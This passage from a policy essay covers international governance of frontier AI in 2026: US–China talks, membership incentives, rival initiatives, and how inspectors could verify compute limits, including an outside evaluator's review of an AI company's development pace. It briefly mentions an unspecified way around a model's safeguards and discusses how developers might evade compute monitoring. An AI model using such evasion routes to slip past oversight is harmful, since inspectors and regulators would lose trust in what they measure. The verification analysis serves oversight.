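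The United States had fairly modest aims for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had held technical discussions but had nothing to announce. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel agreed in September, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

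The meeting's main result on AI was an understanding about weapons. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails". The two countries were still competing, however. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

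An oral understanding of this kind does not define a major military operation or specify how much a person has to do. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would then be involved in every decision but would not really be making it. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because they would need to see military software and command procedures.

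Even so, both governments may keep the promise without inspection, because each has its own reasons to want its commanders in charge. The incident channel is similar, since each side decides what to report and neither gives up any of its lead. This is roughly what Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, because the two governments have agreed only on things that need no intrusive inspection.

But inspection is not yet their main obstacle. In Shenzhen Trump called AI "almost completely good", and back in Washington the next day he said that "whoever wins SI wins". In the two-state model, these views mean a low p and very high V and L. A government with these beliefs will race even if it is certain that its rival would hold back, so better inspection won't change its mind. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in nuclear arms control, both sides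 have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

Trump left some room for agreement after the summit when he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars in value. For now, an agency might achieve more by working on estimates of the danger than by asking for access to laboratories. If American and Chinese scientists tested models with the same methods and compared reports of serious incidents, their governments would at least be arguing from the same evidence about p. Sharing test methods was already one of Bessent's aims for the dialogue, and it would not require either country to reveal its most valuable secrets.

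## How reluctant states could be brought in

Shared evidence about the danger may persuade some governments to hold back, but governments also weigh what they would gain by joining an agency and lose by staying out. In the two-state model, a reward for restraint raises the score for holding back, and a penalty lowers the score for racing. There are four main ways to build membership: a leading power can set the rules, members can receive benefits in return for restraint, a small club can limit trade with outsiders, or the United Nations can create a body open to every state.

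### Rules from a leading power

In a 2006 article for the US military, Vandermolen compared strategies for regulating molecular nanotechnology. The United States could impose regulation on the rest of the world, which Vandermolen called the hegemonic approach, or take a cooperative approach and help an international organisation to regulate. Either would work only if it removed most of a country's possible reasons for developing the technology alone. Vandermolen therefore adopted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's plan to distribute restricted nanofactories, with most attention to the poorest regions. A government that refused to give up its own programme could be denied the nanofactories.

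Vandermolen rejected the hegemonic approach on technical and diplomatic grounds. An American programme working alone could lose the race, because Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India were all doing nanotechnology research and a rival could draw on scientists from many countries. If the American programme won, being the only power with the technology would damage the country's reputation. Vandermolen thought an international organisation was more likely to finish first and to get others to accept its rules, but expected it to have great difficulty keeping its work secret.

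The article also considers doing without an agency. If governments left the technology to the market, several programmes would probably succeed, and the leading state would be less willing to accept rules that would end its lead. Vandermolen compared this approach to giving every country a nuclear reactor and assuming that nobody would build a bomb. Vandermolen rejected a ban for much the same reasons as Hughes, and added that nobody could check whether states were complying. Poor countries would be especially tempted to break it, because molecular manufacturing could help them purify water, build cheap houses and generate power.

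The technical argument against the hegemonic approach is weaker for AI in 2026 than it was for nanotechnology in 2006, because American companies lead in AI. The diplomatic argument against it is stronger, as Europe's experience in June showed. Vandermolen's point about leaders has also held up well, since the United States has been the more reluctant party in the talks on AI. This is a problem for the cooperative strategy, which needs the leading power to share control while it is still ahead, when it has the least reason to do so.

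### Benefits in return for restraint

The best-known example is the nuclear bargain that Chesterman wanted to copy, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology. States wrote this bargain into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

Fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, recalls that President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. There are now nine. It is hard to say how much the offer of reactors contributed. Trager also credits the partial test ban of 1963, an American promise to keep Germany from getting the bomb, and guarantees of protection for states that went without one.

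Critics whom Trager cites argue that sharing peaceful technology has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. The usual example is India, which made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the case counts more against generous sharing than against the treaty's bargain. It still shows the risk of handing over equipment before the recipient has accepted inspections.

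Trager recommends a similar arrangement for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. A few powerful states would be allowed to develop them and would have an interest in stopping their spread, while states that declined to build them would receive security guarantees. Trager reasons that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the strongest states. This may be realistic, and a similar bargain over general AI can bring in countries that are behind, but it would give the United States and China no reason to stop racing each other, which is most of the danger.

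An AI bargain could avoid the problem that India exposed. Unlike a country that receives a reactor, members that used a model over the internet would not possess the technology, so they could benefit from it without being able to alter it or remove its safeguards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something close to this. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes his proposal as one in which an international forum led by Washington would set global standards, and countries that followed them would get access to the technology.

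Protection might be the most attractive benefit. Görgen reports that the US Treasury runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which uses frontier models to find and deal with weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure. Most countries could not build anything like it. An agency that offered its members the same service would give them a modest version of the security guarantees that helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

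### What happened when Washington cut off access

The drawback of access over the internet is that the supplier can end it at any moment. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

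Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the order, a letter from the US commerce secretary. Anthropic would need a separate licence before giving any foreign person access anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method was narrow and that other companies' models could already do what it made possible. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

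About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use the more capable model again, according to Accascina, a former UN development official. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

It alarmed Europe all the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more technology of its own. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models itself. But Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like these and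 should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

Contracts alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey its government. Any promise of access therefore has to bind the government too, and Washington has so far declined to make one. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the European Union's most senior digital official made such guarantees the top request when signing up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but did not get them. The G7 countries also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but Reiners writes that the United States has only tightened its controls on frontier models since.

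Reiners considers the fear of a "kill switch" overblown, arguing that officials reacted hastily to a security problem with the only legal tool they had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its own most profitable companies. That is a plausible reading of the motive. But the supply did stop overnight in June, and a government deciding whether to give up its own AI programme cares more about that risk than about the motive.

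Vandermolen saw the same difficulty with nanofactories. Designers could make the machines depend on a special ingredient and then ration it, which would give the agency more leverage over their owners. But the ingredient would become at least as valuable as oil, and the plan to make the technology freely available would fail. An AI agency would also need to limit its leverage. Its treaty could require notice before any supplier withdrew access, allow longer suspensions only after the board had found a breach, and let members run the models in guarded data centres on their own territory. These rules would take away some of the United States' freedom to act in an emergency, so the treaty would probably still have to allow short suspensions without notice, perhaps of a few days.

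Without such a promise, countries can turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off after publication. Reiners expects Europeans to find Chinese ones tempting because they perform well and cost much less to run. A country that relies on them has less reason to accept conditions in return for American models.

### A club that limits trade with outsiders

A club can also raise the cost of staying out. Suppose that members control a share m of the world market in some group of goods and trade those goods only with one another. A country that could trade with nobody would lose s, and following the club's rules costs c. An outsider loses about sm, because it cannot trade with members. If it joins, it loses s(1 − m), because it can no longer trade with outsiders, and it also pays c. It is better off joining if

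m > ½ + c/(2s)

If s is 5 and c is 2, the club needs more than 70% of the market before joining pays. With a smaller share, members suffer more than the countries they exclude, and the club may fall apart. Once the club passes that threshold, each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. The calculation treats all economies alike, but a smaller club can succeed if its members make something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere.

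The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-tested example. It phased out ozone-destroying chemicals used mainly in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped buying non-members' refrigerators and other listed products that contained them. To ensure a large membership from the start, the negotiators required at least eleven parties, with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption between them, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

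Fewer than fifty parties signed the original Montreal Protocol, but every UN member state had joined by 2009. The trade limits were only part of the reason. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was promised. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could see a market for substitutes. The threat to trade probably worked as well as it did because developing countries were also offered funding and more time to comply.

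Two details of the treaty matter for AI. A non-member could keep trading if the members agreed that it was following the rules. The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers had no practical way to recognise such goods.

That second problem would be much worse with AI. Customs officers could hardly apply the import ban in the certification plan of Trager, Kreps and Harack, because a program, a drug or a car part looks the same whether or not an unapproved model helped to design it. A club could more easily withhold things it can count or switch off, such as advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and access to models. Withholding chips and chip-making machines would put the most pressure on reluctant states, because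 few countries produce them.

Even these would be hard to withhold together. According to Reiners, the EU joined Pax Silica only after receiving informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML. The United States relaxed its own controls on chips for China in 2025, reasoning that scarcity would only give the Chinese market to Huawei, and has since tightened some of them again. The Montreal Protocol faced this problem less because a country that made its own banned chemicals still could not sell them to members, whereas a country that makes its own AI chips can use them at home.

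Pax Silica's membership test is also wrong for a safety club. Sytnik, in the Russian column *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining China's rival organisation could be expelled from Pax Silica. Under such a rule, a country could lose its access to chips even if it followed every safety standard. A club modelled on the Montreal Protocol would trade with any country whose developers accepted the limits, so China could qualify without joining an American alliance.

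A club would currently have very little molecular manufacturing technology to withhold, since nobody sells fabricators. If the technology arrives, trade limits may come too late to matter, because a country with its own factory could make most of what it used to import. Members would therefore have to agree on the rules while they still controlled the specialised microscopes and tools that early research needs.

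### A universal body under the United Nations

A UN body has the broadest claim to legitimacy and would give a voice to countries with no frontier AI companies. Accascina argues that the UN already does a lot about the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build, test and release it. A UN scientific panel published its first global assessment of AI in July 2026, but no UN staff can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States already test new models under voluntary agreements with the main companies. Accascina would set up a small UN evaluation unit, using existing bodies such as the UN's International Computing Centre, and ask the companies to extend those agreements to it. The other 191 member states could then use the results too.

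Starting with a small unit is sensible because it would need no treaty. But the American order of June 2026 would have stopped most of the unit's work, because non-American evaluators would have needed a licence even to use the models. Voluntary cooperation by the companies would not have removed that requirement.

Accascina compares the present to 1953, when an agreement between Washington and Moscow also looked impossible, and says that both came to prefer being able to see what the other was doing. The precedent is weaker than this account suggests, because neither superpower had to open its weapons programme to the IAEA. They had agreed to a system for monitoring other countries, which is much easier than agreeing to monitor each other.

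Universal talks can also be very slow. Trager describes governments spending eight years discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. Most favoured rules, but they found almost no common ground, and in December 2021 they barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion in 2022. A UN body would also have trouble including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member. A club could find a way to include it, though China would object.

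### Where the efforts of 2026 fit

Five initiatives launched or proposed in 2026 use parts of these approaches.

| Initiative | Approach | Members | Powers | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call (September) | Universal body | Leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission, as of 21 September | None; asks UN members to explore an institution | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan |
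| World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (July) | Benefits, open to all states | 38 founding states, including China, Russia and Brazil | Coordinates standards, training and joint projects | All G7 and EU countries, India |
| Paris Call (November) | Small club without trade limits | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | None; voluntary promises | United States, China, Google, Meta |
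| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Rules agreed among major powers | None yet; Britain will seek it through the G20 | Not settled | Most smaller states |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal (November) | Universal body | None yet; addressed to all countries | Proposed framework with independent oversight | Depends on who agrees |

The Finnish–Norwegian statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closest to asking for the kind of agency that could restrain frontier AI. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. It does not commit anyone to creating that institution, but the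 signatories include the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines give the group some leverage.

WAICO is the only one of the five with a founding treaty. Representatives of 29 states signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, and by 12 August China counted 38 founders. China's legislature has since ratified the agreement (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). According to Sytnik, each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. Membership brings benefits. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and centres for applying AI, and will give 30 countries a weather-warning system.

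WAICO imposes no restraint on its members in return. It covers only civilian AI, has no permanent body of independent experts, and leaves disputes to consultation without compulsory arbitration. It can accept voluntary donations with no limit on any one donor's share, so China could end up paying for most of it. A country gives up almost nothing by joining, which helps explain why WAICO has grown quickly and why membership is a poor guide to how a country will behave. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* describes Brazil's decision as a hedge, since Brazil is also drafting an AI law modelled on Europe's. Kazakhstan has hedged the most. It belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and its president signed the Finnish–Norwegian call.

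The Paris Call brings in companies directly, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that ignored these promises would suffer only some damage to its reputation, and not signing would do even less damage.

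One advantage of Britain's proposal is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the compact to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Trager's certifying body could begin with a G20 declaration of this sort. But the group's record so far suggests that its members will find it easier to agree on promoting AI than on limiting it. On 2 September its innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presents the statement as the American answer to WAICO and lists its subjects as pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains.

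UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set the only deadline, which is one year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A year is enough for a declaration and perhaps for an evaluation unit like Accascina's, but probably not for a treaty with inspectors, given the eight years in Geneva.

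Combining these efforts is probably the most promising course. Countries that signed the Finnish–Norwegian call could start certifying one another now, promise members secure access to models and defensive tools, and trade in chips with any country that met the same standards. They would need the United States for much of the supply, so they would have to persuade it that a larger group of safe customers was worth a binding promise of access. The G20 could endorse the standards in 2027, and a UN body could take over once enough states had adopted them.

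None of the five initiatives covers nanoweapons. Their texts and stated aims concern AI, and WAICO excludes military uses. Vandermolen warned in 2006 that molecular nanotechnology could be ten or fifty years away, and that setting up an organisation to control it would take many years of diplomacy. Trager's proposal for permanent bodies that monitor new technologies as they appear would cover nanoweapons without a separate negotiation. The founders of an AI institution could achieve much the same by letting its members vote later to add a nanotechnology rulebook.

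## How inspectors would look for breaches

Governments will give up a dangerous technology more readily if they can find out whether others have given it up too. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement, and inspectors usually do it in a cycle. A state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration with instruments and routine visits. If they notice an anomaly, something that does not fit the declaration, they ask the state to explain it. A poor answer can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspectors then report what they saw, and the treaty's governing body decides whether the state has broken the rules.

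Iran's case went through this cycle slowly. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. Earlier routine inspections had missed the work because they covered the sites that Iran had declared. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach until September 2005. The Soviet germ weapons programme never went through such a cycle because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it was defectors who revealed the programme.

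### Declarations and the chip count

An AI declaration would list a state's large data centres, the chips in each and the training runs planned there. Inspectors could check the number of chips against the records of the factories that made them. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

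The START I treaty on nuclear missiles offers a way to monitor a chip factory from outside. Inspectors from the other country stayed at certain plants around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited, such as a missile. Finished chips also have to leave through a gate, though in much smaller boxes. The method would not work at a data centre, because a trained AI model can leave as a file sent over a network.

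The chip count would have to be very accurate. Suppose that factories have shipped a million H100 chips, that declared data centres hold 970,000 and that owners can prove they scrapped 25,000. The missing 5,000 are half a percent of the total, which could easily be a bookkeeping error. But at full rated speed they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in a little over two days. Many advanced chips were sold before anyone thought of tracking them, so an agency would have to begin with a census of existing chips and accept that it would miss some.

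### Routine monitoring

Wasil, Reed and their co-authors describe ten methods and group them by whose cooperation they need. States can use five of them without the suspected state's consent: satellite and infrared images, informants, energy data, customs records and financial records. Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that state's permission. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses automatically, needs an agreement that includes the main chip manufacturers. Any of these methods can fail, so they recommend using several with different weaknesses.

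Energy data shows how they work in practice. A site that uses E joules of electricity can have performed at most

C = ηE

operations, where η is the number of operations its chips perform per joule. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 700 watts, so η is roughly 1.4 × 10¹². A data centre whose H100s draw 10 megawatts for 30 days can therefore perform up to 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If a state has declared a much smaller site, the electricity bill will contradict it.

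By the same calculation, a meter could miss a breach at a large site. If the chips in a data centre draw 100 megawatts, a 1% error is one megawatt, and H100s drawing that much power could perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. That is almost four times the MIRI draft's limit. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can equal enough material for a bomb.

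Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has extracted the secret key it uses to reply. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The network would show that a chip had not gone to another continent, but not which building it was in or what it was doing.

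Informants can reveal breaches that instruments miss, as they did in the Iranian and Soviet cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three informants helped it obtain a $415 million settlement from the bank Merrill Lynch, and they shared $83 million. An AI agency could offer similar rewards and protection abroad. These would work best against a large company, where many people would know about a secret training run, and worst in a state that watches its scientists closely. Wasil, Reed and their co-authors suggest regular interviews in person, so that employees can speak to an inspector without seeking one out.

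### What the instruments miss

None of these methods reliably shows what a computation is for. The same chips, drawing the same power, can train a banned model, run a permitted one for customers or simulate the climate. Software can tell some of these uses apart by the pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that one such system recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but its users were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested how well it would work if they were. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because a better training method may consist of a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head.

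Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table compares some of them.

| What inspectors check | What it shows | What it leaves open | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade data and a chip registry | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where older chips are now | Trade data now; a registry soon |
| Power use | The most computing a site can have done | The purpose of the computing | Now, for rough estimates |
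| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | What happens between visits | Now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | Soon |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Whether they served a banned purpose | Needs research |
| Repeating parts of a training run | That the declared training took place | Training on other chips | Needs research |

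The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters built into their chips, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip-making may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to impose a common design.

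Repeating parts of a training run is the most direct way to check what a developer did. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and a record of the data used. An inspector picks random segments between saved points, repeats the training for each and compares the results with the saved parameters. If a developer has falsified 1% of the segments, checking 100 random segments exposes the fraud 63% of the time, and checking 300 exposes it 95% of the time. The inspector needs a computer that both sides trust. The method also works only alongside an accurate chip count, because it cannot detect a second training run on undeclared chips.

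Even a perfect count of operations would miss some routes to a dangerous model. A developer can transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or enlarge a model after training it below the threshold. Small companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far less capable than the leading ones, but the technique weakens the assumption that serious training needs one large building.

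Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal tools do not exist yet, but argue that giving inspectors more access can often replace them. An inspector who can enter a data centre and read its records has less need for a meter inside every chip. Governments that want an agreement before better hardware is available will have to let inspectors in.

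### Challenge inspections and managed access

Most anomalies turn out to be innocent. Suppose inspectors visit 50 data centres every month and 2% of visits to an honest site raise a false alarm, which gives about 12 false alarms a year. If one site cheats for three months and inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting it on each visit, they can expect only 0.6 genuine alarms, so about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which adapts a framework used by the IAEA and draws on interviews with 18 experts, therefore judges each method by its false alarms as well as its effectiveness. An agency also needs follow-up procedures that an innocent state can tolerate.

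The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours.

Managed access rules protect secrets during the visit. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one or two inspectors to a particular room. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable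 effort to answer the suspicion another way. While the two sides negotiate access, inspectors can monitor the exits so that nobody removes evidence.

The limit on samples matters most, because an analyst can report that a sample contains no nerve agent without learning what else the factory makes. This comes close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which inspectors learn only whether a state is cheating. Managed access is well designed, but no serious dispute has tested it. In the convention's first 25 years, members practised challenge inspections but never demanded a real one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and may face an accusation in return.

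Some existing inspection methods would transfer easily to AI. Inspectors could choose racks of chips at random, compare serial numbers with the declaration and read logs that show the size of each job but not its content. Wasil, Reed and their co-authors propose limited access of this kind, which would let inspectors rule out an unauthorised training run without seeing exactly what the chips were working on. AI has no equivalent of testing a sample, because a data centre contains no forbidden substance to find. The closest thing to a yes-or-no test is whether the total computation exceeded a limit.

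### Why the biological weapons protocol collapsed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a similar system. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995 and had a long draft by 2001. Altmann notes that it included challenge inspections in pharmaceutical laboratories, managed access and sampling. In July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the draft, even with changes, and the talks stopped. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. The United States stayed in the convention. According to Hughes, developing countries had also held up the talks by insisting that the system help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

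The American objection had some technical basis. Inspectors cannot account for quantities of microbes as they do for nuclear material, because a few microbes can grow into a large stock within days. Vaccine plants use much the same equipment as weapons plants, and the staff could sterilise it before inspectors arrived. A clean result would therefore prove little, and taking a sample could reveal a company's most valuable strain. Inspectors learn more from visiting a chemical plant, and the visit exposes fewer trade secrets.

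But Washington offered no inspection system in its place, and even imperfect inspections would have made a secret programme more expensive and more dangerous to run. Its worry about biodefence was partly about projects it had not disclosed. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The plant, which made only harmless bacteria, was good evidence that a small facility is hard to detect, but it was also the sort of project that a declaration would have revealed.

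### Nanotechnology laboratories

A laboratory working towards molecular manufacturing would be at least as hard to find. Peterson and colleagues warned that a few people could do the work with general-purpose equipment. The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026 needed a scanning tunnelling microscope, a vacuum chamber and small amounts of chemicals. Many universities use such equipment for unrelated research. From outside, a weapons project would look like any other physics department, and even an inspector inside might have to read the laboratory notebooks to tell the difference.

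Altmann's verification measures are meant for finished devices. Inspectors would visit military bases, training grounds, factories and research institutes to look by eye for small missiles, metal-free guns and robots larger than a few centimetres. For robots smaller than about a millimetre, they would carry portable microscopes and have the right to enter biological laboratories, in case someone was turning insects into machines. Altmann thought the methods of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be enough for new chemical agents. He accepted that investigators could judge only after an attack whether a person had controlled the decision to fire, because a weapon's owner could easily change its software.

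These measures are reasonable for weapons that an army has to take outdoors to test and practise with, but they are much weaker in a laboratory. A scanning-probe microscope typically covers a square no more than a tenth of a millimetre wide, and one image takes several minutes. A bench top of one square metre contains 100 million such squares, so at five minutes each an inspector would need about 950 years to search it. Inspectors can use microscopes to help identify a suspicious object, but only if someone tells them where to look.

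Altmann also saw that strict inspection would conflict with the work of armed forces. People accept inspectors in factories and accounting departments, but armies prepare for war partly by keeping their technology secret. Altmann concluded that new technologies might eventually make national armed forces an unreliable way to provide security, and that states would need stronger international law and criminal courts. That may be right in the long run, but an agency would have to start work before those changes happen.

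Freitas suggested using satellites to look for unexplained hot spots that might mean replicators were at work. The idea is sound for mass production but not for research. At 100 million joules per kilogram, a factory making one kilogram an hour would give off about 28 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as ten kitchen ovens. If satellites could pick out an unexplained source of 10 megawatts, they would notice the factory only when it was making 60 tonnes a week. With output doubling weekly, it would reach that rate in eight and a half weeks. If inspectors then took three weeks to confirm the sighting, output would have grown another eightfold. A design that wasted a thousandth as much energy, which Drexler thought possible in theory, could make 60,000 tonnes a week before anyone detected it.

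For now, keeping track of the scientists would be more useful than searching for machines. Few groups can do mechanosynthesis, and they publish their results. An agency could keep a list of them, visit openly and ask what they planned to do next. It should also note if they stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is only a hint, since companies also keep discoveries to themselves, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask the group why it stopped.

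### Outsiders inside an AI company

AI inspectors face the reverse problem, because they know where the leading developers are but not what happens inside them. In 2026, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to one developer, Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

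The visit exposed a misleading declaration. METR compared the report Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which outsiders could not have known from the published version.

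Even with good access, METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. If a treaty had limited the acceleration to 1.5 times, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that much of the key evidence had several plausible readings. Researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together.

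The public saw even less, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that evidence was missing, but it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

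McCandlish's reason is serious, because publishing the secrets of faster AI development could speed up the race that an agency exists to slow. But an agency could not let the company under inspection decide what other governments see. A better rule would let a state keep technical details from the public while a second team of inspectors from different countries examined the same evidence in secret. The agency would also need a right of entry, whereas METR was there at Anthropic's invitation.

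AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computer use. This would let them enforce rules that satellites cannot check, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves. The article argues that this needs no new technology, since most AI companies already record what their employees do on screen. It also argues that the companies would lose few secrets, because rival states can already steal them.

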